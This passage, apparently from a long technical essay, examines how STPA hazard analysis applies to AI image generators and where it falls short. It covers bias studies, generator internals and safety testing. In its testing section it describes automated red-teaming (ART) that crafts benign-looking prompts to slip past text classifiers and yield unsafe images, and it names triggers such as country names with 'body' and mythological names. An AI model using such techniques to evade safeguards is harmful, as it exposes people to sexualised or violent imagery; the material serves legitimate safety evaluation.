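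The *Primer* makes modest claims for Thomas's systematic method of filling that blank. It presents the method as guidance for newcomers, a way to keep the wording consistent, and a help in finding unsafe control actions that a less orderly search might miss.

### Sixteen contexts and a hundred billion billion

Thomas demonstrates the method on the doors of a train. One part of the analysis looks for contexts in which it would be unsafe not to open them. Four conditions matter, and each has two values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 contexts. The *Primer* reduces these to six rows by combining contexts in which some of the conditions make no difference:

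| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Person in doorway | Contexts covered | Unsafe not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | 8 | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | 1 | No |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | 1 | No |
| Stopped | No | No | No | 1 | No |

Withholding the command is unsafe in five of the 16 contexts. Given these four conditions, the table is complete as long as the values of each condition cover every possibility. Thomas warns that "open" and "closed" seem to describe a door fully, but it can also be partly open.

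Larger tables are manageable too. An analyst can write general rules, such as "opening the doors while the train is moving is always hazardous", and have software apply them to every row. The software can also flag rows where two rules conflict or no rule applies. Thomas reports that a few rules have been enough to fill in tables of hundreds of rows.

Suppose an analyst describes a prompt by 20 attributes, such as the subject's age, clothes, pose and surroundings, and gives each attribute 10 possible values. That makes 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. At 4 billion pictures a week, the rate OpenAI reports for its tools, drawing each combination once would take about 480 million years. Even with two values for each attribute, there would be more than a million combinations.

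Defenders of STPA can reasonably reply that a context is a general condition, not a single prompt. A train's speed can take infinitely many values, but the table needs only "moving" and "stopped". "Emergency" covers fire, smoke, toxic gas and anything else that requires passengers to leave.

Google gives the example of one of its programs, which reduces the computing resources reserved for a service when the service consistently uses less than its quota. The reduction is unsafe if it leaves the service with less than it needs, and that one condition covers every service and every possible quota. UCA-3 in the worked example also needs only one condition, because the prompt check either has or has not approved the exact text that the rewriter sends, regardless of the text's content.

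The hard part is choosing the conditions. According to Thomas, analysts can derive them from the hazards, the feedback in the diagram and other knowledge of the system and its surroundings. This is easy for the train, because the hazard "Doors close on a person in the doorway" practically names the condition to check. But H-1 in the worked example is a picture that sexualises or demeans people, and nobody could work out from it that combining the name of a country with the word "body" reliably produces nude pictures. An analyst would have to know this already, or know enough about the training pictures to suspect it.

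An analyst can avoid the problem by writing a condition broad enough to cover unknown cases. UCA-1 does this with "when the request is vague and the generator's defaults would supply a stereotype". That wording covers every stereotype, but only because it restates the harm, and nobody can tell from a request whether the condition applies. Thomas argues that the controller's process model must include the context, because a controller cannot make safe decisions unless it can distinguish safe contexts from unsafe ones. A door controller can measure whether the train is moving, and Google's program can measure how much a service uses, although a wrong measurement led to a significant outage in 2021. A rewriter has no equivalent measurement of what the generator is about to draw.

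STPA can therefore list nearly all the contexts that concern approvals, timing and the order of steps, because designers created those conditions and software can check them. For contexts that concern the content of pictures, the list depends on what somebody already knows about the harm. Developers can learn more by sampling prompts, but that knowledge comes from the tests, not from the table.

### Losses that people dispute

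Even the train table is complete only for a particular list of losses. In one row, the train stands at a platform with no emergency and nobody in the doorway, and the doors stay shut. Thomas marks this as safe because it leads to none of the three hazards in the example. He adds in a footnote that the same behavior would count as hazardous if the analysis included inconvenience to passengers.

People disagree much more about harm from pictures than about harm from train doors. Suppose a user asks for "a person" and the rewriter adds an ethnicity to make the product's pictures more varied. Some people would say this distorts the request, while others would say that leaving the ethnicity out implies that people are white by default. If a team lists both losses, STPA will expose the conflict, much as it does when a fire breaks out on a moving train, but the team still has to decide what the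 rewriter should do.

Using raters does not remove the disagreement either. If two of six raters find a picture demeaning, it counts as a hazard under a threshold of one third but not under a threshold of one half. Analysts cannot determine which threshold is right by studying the control structure.

The method also does not cover a loss that nobody named. The rule that every unsafe control action must lead to a listed hazard is a useful safeguard, and it led to H-4 being added to the worked example, but it helps only if the analyst already thinks an unlisted case is important. For example, dignity was missing from the losses in the 2023 case study by Rismani and colleagues, and an omission like that carries through to every later table.

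### Comparisons with other methods

An incomplete list can still be better than the alternatives. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. Leveson's chapter in the *Primer* describes several of these comparisons:

| System | Earlier or rival analysis | Result with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| US missile defence system | Standard hazard analyses | Two people found enough flaws in three months to delay deployment by six |
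| Japanese cargo spacecraft | Fault tree | Everything in the fault tree, plus further scenarios, mostly involving design and software |
| Nuclear power plant | Fault trees, FMEA and others, each applied by experts | The only method to find the scenario of a real accident, which the analysts did not know about |
| Blood gas analyser | FMEA by a team over a year: 75 scenarios | One person in two weeks: 175 scenarios |

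The blood gas analyser gives the most striking numbers, but the totals are hard to interpret because a scenario has no standard size, and an analyst can turn one into three by describing it in more detail. More importantly, nine of the 175 scenarios led to the behaviour that caused a recall of the device, and the FMEA had missed that behaviour. Leveson does not say whether the person who did the STPA knew about the recall. The nuclear plant is better evidence because the analysts did not know what they were supposed to find.

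Leveson's 2026 article describes what she considers the most scientific comparison so far, a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant. The rival method was HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team considers what would happen if flow, pressure or another quantity departed from the design. A HAZOP team had analysed the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it began operating and had recommended 436 actions. None called for closing a gas supply valve when another unit shut down, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

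A separate STPA team then analysed the same system using only information from before it began operating. Both teams included people with more than a decade of experience in their method, and neither knew about the incident. The STPA team identified the incident's causes and the right corrections with less than half the people and time. It could also ask specific questions about the system as they arose. The comparison is well designed, but it covers only one plant and one incident.

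Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies compare STPA with HAZOP. She adds that the published ones often use very simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams, which would make STPA look worse than it is. But much of the favourable evidence comes from the method's developers, who may be more likely to hear about successes.

The same caution applies to a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). In the study, experts from aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. The organisers did not tell them which problems had later appeared in service. The experts found real flaws that independent teams had overlooked and recommended that their organisations use the method.

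These experts did not invent STPA, so their judgement is valuable. But Thomas helped develop STPA, Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors, and the main findings don't include a count of flaws found or missed. Most of the experts also believed that STPA would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. That opinion is weaker evidence, because two famous crashes had already revealed those problems.

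Google has applied STPA to software services, which are closer to an image product. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers worked part-time for five months on a pilot study of one service's reliability. The defects they identified "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come first, which presumably means that fixing the defects would have prevented the incidents. The estimate was made in hindsight, and the account does not compare STPA with another review of the same service. Google has since reported finding hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, with each analysis taking engineer-weeks.

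Together, these results are a good reason to use STPA on software whose parts interact in complicated ways, but they do not show that its lists are complete. An analysis that includes one known accident may still omit others. A test of completeness would have to count the later incidents that the analysts missed.

### Whether two analysts would produce the same list

One way to estimate what a list leaves out is to have two teams analyse the same product separately. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the teams find *a* and *b* hazards, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

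*N = a × b / m*

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 50, including 20 that both found. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 hazards between them, so about 30 remain. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If some hazards are hard for both teams to find, their lists will overlap more than the formula assumes and the estimate will be too low.

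The fertiliser study and the blood gas study each had only one STPA analysis, so they cannot provide these numbers. The aviation experts worked on individual projects as well as in groups, which was a good opportunity to measure agreement, but the main findings do not include such a measure. Without it, nobody can tell how much of an STPA list comes from the method and how much from the person using it.

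Repeating an analysis takes little effort with a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* tested five models on the same three systems: a car's emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. For every control action, the software created one slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action. The model had to fill each slot with an example or explain why none applied. The paper calls this "completeness by construction".

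GPT-4o nevertheless averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. Part of the difference must come from the control structures, which each model drew for itself before the software created the slots. With four slots for each control action, an average of 183 requires at least 46 control actions per system, whereas 45 could come from as few as 12. The software kept the models from skipping a type, but it could not ensure that their diagrams included every control action.

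The slots also limit the search for contexts, because each holds only one unsafe control action. The handbook's table for aircraft brakes has three "provided" entries, and the software would have room for only one of them. Its analysis would meet its own rule for completeness but omit two entries that Leveson and Thomas listed.

When the researchers repeated the test with different random settings, four of the models gave fairly stable numbers. A model's results can therefore be consistent across runs but differ greatly from those of other models, so consistency is weak evidence of completeness. Agreement between models is also difficult to measure, because two models may describe the same hazard in different words. Matching entries by shared words showed 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than matching them by meaning.

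Other tests are more encouraging but less informative about omissions. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report that language models completed STPA tasks "with a high degree of accuracy" on real analyses by engineers and researchers. If accuracy means agreement with those analyses, a model can score well while missing everything the engineers missed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models were effective at working through its six-part checklist, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, an undated paper that uses a smoke alarm as its main example, warns that a long and fluent list can create an "illusion of completeness". It recommends measuring how many known hazards a model finds and comparing the model's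 work with that of experienced analysts.

Stronger models will probably do better. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered all eight safety principles the researchers had derived for their own software, while a weaker pair recovered three. For an image product, stronger models could be most useful for suggesting contexts, because their training text covers far more history and culture than any one engineer knows. A model might well suggest historical scenes as a case where the rewriter should not add variety. It is less likely to suggest that a particular rewriter will treat "a group of rich people" differently from "rich people", because that difference may not be recorded anywhere until somebody tries both prompts.

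## Harms that arise inside the generator, where no control structure can be drawn

An STPA diagram of an image product shows text going into the generator and a picture coming out, with nothing in between. That is enough detail to analyze a fault such as UCA-3, where the wrong text reaches the generator, but not harms that arise inside the generator, such as the suggestive picnic pictures from DALL·E 3 and, most likely, the white volunteers from Nano Banana Pro.

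STPA may not help with harmful images that come from harmless prompts, for two reasons. The generator has no internal parts with assigned duties, so an analyst has no controllers to draw. The structure around the generator can also change with every request, model update or new tool, so even a correct diagram may soon be out of date.

In their 2023 case study, Rismani and colleagues acknowledged that it was "challenging to break down the model architecture into specific components" or to model it as a control structure. PHASE, their later guideline, adds that developers sometimes do not understand what a model has learned.

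In many image generators, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to guide the removal of noise. An analyst could draw these as two boxes with an arrow between them, but both parts help produce every detail of every picture, and neither has the specific job of choosing, say, a patient's skin colour. The analyst therefore has no separate command to examine for that choice, and cannot work out what information each part needs for it, which was possible for the prompt rewriter in the worked example.

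### Black doctors and white children

In *Reflections before the storm*, Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens (2023) tried to reverse the medical aid stereotype of white doctors treating Black children. The image generator Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it mostly failed when they asked it to show the doctors treating the children. In more than 350 pictures, the children were nearly always Black, and Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22.

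A tester who tried each half of the request separately would have found nothing wrong. The failure is emergent in Leveson's sense, like that of the rental cars stuck on the ferry. An engineer could name the two things that interacted on the ferry, but here the interaction was among numerical weights, and nobody had assigned any of them to represent doctors or children.

The study tested only one generator, now old. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in seven newer generators, including GPT-Image-1.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. The prompts described emergencies such as a drowning or an apartment fire without specifying who anyone was. Men made up 85.7 percent of the people in danger and 69.0 percent of the nearest bystanders. Older people made up 7.9 and 3.4 percent of those groups.

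To compare these pictures with matched scenes that had no emergency, Tang and colleagues measured how far each group's share was from an equal share:

*DBS = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − 1/n|*

Here *n* is the number of groups and *pᵢ* is the share of group *i*. The shares of men and women were each 35.7 percentage points from one half among the people in danger, and 19.0 points among the bystanders. The average of the two, 27.3, is the gender score for emergencies. The gender score for ordinary scenes was 15.5. The average score for gender, age and skin tone rose from 13.8 in ordinary scenes to 22.1 in emergencies.

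An equal share is a debatable standard, since men drown more often than women, and the labels came from a majority vote of three AI models. But the rise from ordinary scenes to emergencies is still a problem for STPA. The condition in the worked example, "the request leaves people's appearance open", would put a quiet street and a street accident in the same row of the table. The generators treated them differently, and an analyst would have found no reason in the control structure to separate them.

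Specifying the bystander did not remove the problem, because it also affected what the bystander did. Female bystanders helped in 55.6 percent of the pictures and male bystanders in 61.5 percent. A rewriter that added "female" to make the pictures more varied could therefore also make the bystander slightly less likely to help.

### How one detail affects another

OpenAI's 2023 card for DALL·E 3 compares two prompts that each described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar in a dimly lit concert venue. The man was "Asian" in one prompt and "African" in the other, and neither prompt mentioned the woman's race. The word "Asian" also made the woman look Asian, but the word "African" had no such effect on her.

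The card shows only a few pictures, so the difference might not appear in a larger test. If it does, it makes contexts harder to list, because the two prompts have the same grammar and the same kind of information, and an analyst would naturally treat them as one case.

Some of this spreading happens in the text encoder, before any drawing begins. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) examined what the encoder had stored for each word. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the numbers for one word or phrase, replaced the rest with blank padding, and had the generator draw from the result. With the prompt "a pool by a table", the numbers for "pool" alone produced a pool table. Of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases, 10.7 percent showed one item's meaning in the other's numbers.

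The influence of context is usually harmless, and language would not work without some of it. But Kaplan and colleagues also found that "a businessman on a runway" produced an airport runway, while "a businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway. A user illustrating an article about airline executives would get a stereotype from a harmless prompt.

The generator mixes information further as it draws. In a process called attention, each region of the developing picture takes in information from the words and from other regions, in varying proportions. Nothing in the design restricts a word to one person or object. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes attention as "a soft, global mixing process" and notes that features routinely pass between things the prompt was meant to keep separate.

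The spread can reach objects even in pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five generators for products such as a laptop or a car, either with no further description or "for" a particular group. Each prompt produced 20 pictures. In 26.6 percent of the combinations of object, generator and group, all 20 had a visual attribute in common, such as rose gold for women's laptops. Naming a group invites some difference, but the prompts did not ask for a colour.

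Choi and colleagues then added instructions meant to reduce the stereotypes. The differences between groups shrank, but the pictures within each group became more alike. In STPA terms, a command intended to prevent one hazard had a side effect on the controlled process that the analyst could not have predicted from its wording.

### Whether current generators still mix people up

Generators have become much better at following explicit descriptions. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBind*, tested how well six of them could depict several people without mixing them up. For each of 508 real photographs of two to four people, the generators had to recreate the photograph from a reference picture of each person, a picture of the empty background and a written description. The descriptions averaged 474 words.

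To detect mixing, Tian and colleagues compared every generated person with every real person in the photograph. Two people may resemble each other to begin with, so they subtracted that resemblance:

*Δ(i, j) = similarity of generated person i to real person j − similarity of real person i to real person j*

A large positive value for two different people means the generator made *i* look too much like *j*. Tian and colleagues set the thresholds using human judgements. The table gives the percentage of generated people who were confused with someone else in the same picture.

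| Generator | Face | Clothes and general appearance | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 13.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 12.8 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 36.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 36.2 | 37.5 | 29.8 |
| OmniGen2 | 30.7 | 34.5 | 32.9 |

HunyuanImage's fairly low figure for faces is misleading, because the model often failed to preserve a face at all and so had less to transfer to the wrong person.

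The two best generators rarely gave someone another person's clothes, but they mixed faces for about one person in eight. The task is harder than drawing from a short prompt, so these rates do not apply to ordinary requests. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. Kaplan and colleagues report that effects like those in their runway example persist in Nano Banana without reference photographs.

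The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A current generator may well draw a Black doctor with a white patient when the prompt clearly describes both. When the prompt does not describe the people, the generator's training may still determine who is shown drowning and who is shown helping. Most benign prompts are short and leave such details open, so following long descriptions more accurately does not remove this source of harm.

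A rewriter could supply the missing descriptions, but only if it describes each person separately. According to *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), existing methods for correcting bias inside the generator apply one adjustment to the whole scene. That works for a portrait, but in a scene with a doctor and a patient it changes both people in the same way, although the stereotype lies in the difference between them.

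### Looking for parts after training

Researchers may be able to find parts inside a trained network even though nobody designed them. Kaplan and colleagues' work on the encoder gives this some support. They collected 110 prompts, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium", in which an ambiguous word had only one sensible meaning but generators tended to draw the wrong one. In 93 percent of cases, the wrong meaning was already present in the encoder's numbers for that word.

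They then encoded the misread phrase on its own and replaced the original numbers with the resulting ones. Misreadings fell from 94 to 14 percent with one version of the FLUX generator and from 79 to 20 percent with another. An engineer could reasonably draw the encoder as a separate box and add this repair as a control action. But the repair requires somebody to know which word the encoder has misread, and the 110 prompts were selected because their intended meanings were obvious to people.

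*DifFRACT* (2026) looks for smaller parts, called features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. In one test the prompt was "a red apple and a blue cup". Tracing what had made the cup blue also revealed a weak contribution from features for red. If that contribution explains how colours leak, strengthening it should turn the cup red. The cup turned red in three of five runs, each with different starting noise. In the other two runs, the red features were absent from the traced network, and strengthening them coloured the background instead.

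This is good evidence that the features cause some colour leakage. But it is a poor basis for a control diagram, which needs the same parts to be present in every run. Here the relevant parts changed when only the random noise had changed.

### The generator as a chemical reaction

Defenders of STPA can answer that the method does not need a controller inside every component. In a reactor, analysts treat the reaction as a controlled process, which operators influence through temperature and flow while they watch the pressure, without drawing a control structure for the molecules. They can treat an image generator the same way, with the rewriter above it in the diagram and the image check supplying feedback.

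This answers the objection about the diagram, but each controller also needs a process model that is good enough for safe decisions. Chemists know that reactions conserve mass and energy, and that within a known range a small change in temperature usually has a small, calculable effect on pressure. A few measurements can therefore cover all the temperatures between them.

The explosion at Moerdijk shows that people can still get the chemistry wrong, but repeating one old test with the new catalyst could have corrected the mistake for the whole plant. A safety team learns much less about one prompt by testing another. The team could see that "African" left the violinist unchanged and wrongly conclude that "Asian" would too.

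The feedback is also worse than in a reactor. A pressure gauge measures the quantity that can burst the reactor, and gives a useful reading before that happens. An image check examines only the finished picture and detects only the harms its developers built it to detect. Treating the generator as a controlled process therefore helps a team stop some harmful pictures from leaving the product, but doesn't help it predict which requests will produce them.

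### A control loop inside the drawing process

In at least one case, engineers have put a control loop inside the image generation process. Whenever the racy-image classifier flagged a picture, DALL·E 3 made a second attempt with steering. According to OpenAI, the steering could nudge borderline pictures towards something more appropriate.

It uses a variant of a technique called classifier guidance. In its standard form, the classifier examines the partly finished picture at each step and calculates which small changes would most improve its score. The sampler adds those changes to the ones it would have made anyway:

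*guided change = usual change + s × change that most improves the classifier's score*

The number *s* sets the strength of the steering. If *s* is too low, the picture stays suggestive, and if *s* is too high, it may lose quality or drift from the request.

STPA works well on this loop. The controller is the software that starts and steers the second attempt, the controlled process is the removal of noise, and the feedback is the classifier's score. An analyst can write unsafe control actions in the normal way:

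- The software does not start a second attempt when the first picture sexualises someone.
- The software steers away from nudity when the user has asked for a picture of a classical statue for an art history lesson.
- The software begins steering too late, after the pose has already taken shape.

The analyst could also find an important loss scenario for the first entry. The same classifier determines whether the system redraws the picture and which way it steers it. If the classifier does not classify a pose as sexual, the system will not redraw the picture, and steering would not have helped if it had. A second, independently trained classifier could reduce this problem, although it might make some of the same mistakes.

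The loop was possible because OpenAI could train a classifier to recognise racy pictures one at a time. It would not work for the white volunteers, since no single picture of a white volunteer is necessarily wrong. The loop also depended on removing noise in steps, whereas OpenAI's 4o image generation, from 2025, is an autoregressive model, which predicts a picture piece by piece. Engineers can therefore create some structure inside a generator, but only for harms they have already identified and can measure as the picture develops.

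### A structure that changes with the request

Newer products are easier to analyse in one way, because more of the work happens in steps that people can inspect. If asked for a poster about this week's farmers' market, a product might search the web, write a plan, draw a draft, compare it with the request and draw it again. A check can cover the search results, the plan and the comments on the draft, but nobody can read why the generator drew a person with a particular skin colour.

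However, a request for a birthday card may involve none of these steps. The number of drafts may vary, and the company could add another tool next month. A diagram of the steps in one request would not describe the steps in the next.

An analyst can handle much of this variation by drawing every connection the product can use. An arrow does not mean that a command is always sent, so the variation becomes part of the context. For example, "the planner sends the generator text from a web page when no check has read that text" applies to one search or twenty. If developers add a tool, they must add its arrows and repeat that part of the analysis.

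This works for approvals and missing feedback, but repeated drafts can also change a picture's content gradually. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a loop in which one model draws a picture, another describes it, and the first draws again from the description. In a small test that began with text and ran five rounds for each of several emotions, the people pictured were mostly young, female and light-skinned. The study's larger experiments, which began with photographs, drifted in the same direction.

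The people pictured in such a loop can change over several rounds even if each description is reasonable and each picture matches its description. A product that compares each draft with the user's original request might avoid this, because the request stays fixed. But if the request doesn't specify age or race, the comparison can't correct changes in those details.

Updates to the generator are harder to handle. In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues argue that STPA can keep up with a system that learns, because an analyst can record changes in what the model has learned as changes in a process model. This makes sense for their insulin controller, whose main output is a dose and whose effect on the patient's blood sugar can be measured. With an image generator, an analyst can note that an update may have changed what the model associates with doctors or laptops, but would have to look at new pictures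 to find out how.

### Adapting STPA to learned components

Some engineers respond to these problems by treating the neural network as a black box and applying STPA to what surrounds it. Hobbs and colleagues (2023), for example, applied STPA to a neural-network control system with run-time assurance, in which separate software can override the network's commands. That software has a clear duty, so an analyst can draw it in the control structure. The image check has a similar role in an image product.

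*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) modifies STPA itself for reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Such a network turns sensor readings directly into actions, so the modified method replaces the control structure with a breakdown of the mission into phases. It then uses experiments to look for loss scenarios.

Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They divide its flight into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and write unsafe control actions for each phase. One is that the network does not avoid an obstacle strongly enough. Strictly, "avoid the obstacle" describes behaviour that people recognise when they watch the drone fly, not a command that the network issues. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest that "unsafe agent actions"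 might be a better name.

To find out when these actions occur, they tested the drone against a single tree in increasing wind:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, 90 percent of the flights succeeded. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles did not vary in size. They also changed the reward and added training in stronger winds, but did not report whether the drone improved.

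The study's conclusion about safety is generous. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres, which the study itself defines as a hazard. The main conditions had only 20 flights each, and 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 14 percent. The study demonstrates how to find a weakness more convincingly than it shows that the drone is safe.

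Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not guaranteed to find every loss scenario. It can show that failures become more common in strong wind, but it gives only limited insight into why the network acts as it does. This makes it weaker than ordinary STPA in the fourth step, where the analyst should explain the cause. In the worked example, the two scenarios for UCA-3 led to different repairs, whereas the main repair for the drone was more training in the conditions where it had failed.

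Someone could adapt RL-STPA to an image generator by replacing the phases of a flight with kinds of request, such as portraits, scenes with several people, and scenes in which one person helps another. Changes to single words could replace changes in wind. The kinds of request would give a team a starting point, and the last of them would have led it towards the doctors and children. But wind speeds have an order, so a drone that copes with 2 metres per second will probably cope with 1. There is no such order between "Asian" and "African", or between a quiet street and a street accident, so a good result for one prompt does not rule out a harmful image for another.

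## Using hazard analysis to direct testing and monitoring

A team that wants to know how its image generator behaves has to test many prompts. STPA can help the team choose them, and the results can reveal contexts to add to the STPA table.

### What each method can find

Testing reveals generator behavior that nobody could work out from a diagram. For example, somebody had to run the prompts in *Beyond the Safety Tax* to learn that prompts combining a country's name with the word "body" produce nude pictures.

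STPA is better than testing at finding faults that the rest of the product hides or that occur only under rare conditions. A classifier that blocks sexual pictures from a newly adjusted generator, as in the 2023 case study by Rismani and colleagues, also hides them from a tester who looks only at delivered pictures. In the worked example, the repeated request that carried an unapproved prompt might occur only when the servers are overloaded, so a test under light load would miss it.

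A team can also use STPA to decide when to repeat its tests. Friedrich and colleagues took the generator they had trained without unsafe pictures and trained it a little further on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which four safety classifiers had judged harmless. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the generator's share of unsafe pictures rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. They think this was probably because the generator had become more capable and realistic. A product team could easily regard such an update as cosmetic, but an analyst who had written "the product team changes the generator's style without repeating the safety tests" would have a reason to object.

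### Automated search for prompts that misfire

Google's Adversarial Nibbler project asked members of the public to write safe-looking prompts that made generators produce unsafe pictures. This is expensive, and it exposes the participants to unpleasant material. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated the search with *ART*, short for Automatic Red-Teaming. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but ART imitates an ordinary user. It works in a loop:

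1. A writer model, which is a language model, starts from "a pic of a cat" and rewrites it to suit a target category, such as violence, and some keywords.
2. The image generator draws the prompt.
3. A guide model, which can process pictures as well as text, suggests how to change the prompt so that the next picture comes closer to the target.
4. The writer model revises the prompt, and the loop repeats 50 times, at about 20 seconds a round.
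5. Judge models then examine the results. Four text classifiers check each prompt. If the prompt passes, the generator draws five pictures from it, and six image classifiers check those.

A prompt counts as a success if it passes the text classifiers and at least one of its five pictures is flagged as harmful. Li and colleagues compared ART with two other automated methods and with captions from a standard collection of everyday photographs. Curiosity trains a language model to write prompts that set off a detector for sexual content. Groot starts from an unsafe prompt and replaces the unsafe words. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were:

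| Source of prompts | Prompts | Judged safe | Safe prompts with a flagged picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday captions | 255 | 248 | 16 |
| Curiosity | 255 | 231 | 113 |
| Groot | 231 | 101 | 70 |
| ART | 1,785 | 1,563 | 1,004 |

ART therefore succeeded with 56.25 percent of all the prompts it wrote, and with 57.87 and 63.31 percent on two later versions of Stable Diffusion. The comparison puts Groot at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues copied its prompts from a paper about other generators.

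The everyday captions help estimate how many of ART's successes could be false alarms. Sixteen of the 248 safe captions (6.45 percent) led to at least one flagged picture, but each caption produced five pictures. The rate per picture was between 1.3 and 1.9 percent, not far from the 0.5 to 1.5 percent that Friedrich and colleagues attributed to classifier errors, so perhaps none of the flagged pictures was harmful. ART's rate is about ten times higher, so classifier errors at that rate cannot explain most of its successes.

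It is less certain that ART's prompts were benign. The writer model was used to elicit harmful pictures, and the text classifiers could assess only the words. For sexual content, the writer model tended to use names from the Bible and Greek mythology, such as Aphrodite. This is a useful discovery because a teacher might ask for a picture of Aphrodite, and few analysts would have put that in an STPA table. Other prompts may hint at violence in ways that a person would notice and a classifier would not. A team using ART would need people to read the successful prompts before treating them as evidence about ordinary users.

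ART's success rate also varied, in no clear pattern, with image size and with a setting for how closely the generator follows the prompt. A product that passes its tests with square images could therefore behave differently with wide ones.

Li and colleagues ran their main tests on generators without safety filters. In smaller case studies, ART also got unsafe pictures from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, whose filters were working. All of these generators are now old, but the method can be run on newer ones because it only needs to send prompts and receive pictures.

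ART's judges examine one picture at a time, so it could not have found the pattern of white volunteers. More recent studies, such as Tang and colleagues' 2026 study of emergencies, measure stereotypes across whole sets of pictures. A search like ART could use such a score as its judge and steer towards the prompts whose pictures are most skewed. This search would be slower because each prompt would need dozens of pictures instead of five.

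### What companies publish

OpenAI tested the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, on a fixed set of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and ran the older Images 2.0 on the same set:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

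None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, although the column appears to show steady progress. The results for single categories are even weaker evidence. For extremism, the rate of forbidden pictures shown was zero for both new models and 2.56 percent for Images 2.0. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of only 39 prompts, in which the older model failed once.

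The sexual category is more relevant to benign prompts. Sunburst produced a safe picture for only 10.4 percent of the prompts in this category, and the safeguards blocked 89.1 percent. The product therefore relies heavily on its checks to stop sexual content, and when the prompt is benign, it relies on the image check alone.

OpenAI also describes reviewing the prompt together with any pictures the user supplies, to look for malicious edits. A photograph of a politician and the words "add handcuffs" are each acceptable alone, but together they make a false picture of an arrest. STPA might lead a team to add this kind of control on the interaction between inputs.

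The card doesn't report how often ordinary prompts produce harmful images. OpenAI warns that its figures are "not representative of how often such prompts arise in production traffic". It also says it has studied how harms occur in production and now evaluates the risk of real harmful output, so it may well have better figures than it publishes. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a separate card for the newer Images 2.6.

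For its text models, OpenAI describes tests closer to real use. It tested GPT-6 Astra partly on difficult requests drawn from production, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on performance in cases users had flagged. The card for Images 2.5 has no such section.

Outside tests of Google's models have a similar limit. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52 percent on a benchmark called T2ISafety, compared with 40 percent for Seedream 4.5, and both did badly on violent and disturbing content. It reports that Nano Banana Pro often changed a prompt to draw something safer, whereas Seedream either blocked the request or let a harmful picture through. These results show how the two products handle difficult prompts, but not how often an ordinary request, such as a parent asking for a birthday card, produces a harmful image.

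### How many clean pictures are enough

Suppose a team draws a random sample of ordinary requests and finds no harmful pictures. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of *n* independent clean pictures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

A thousand pictures, none of them harmful, show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. The results from the 39 prompts about extremism are compatible with a failure rate of about 7 percent on such prompts. A team needs about three million pictures, again with none harmful, to show that the rate is below one in a million.

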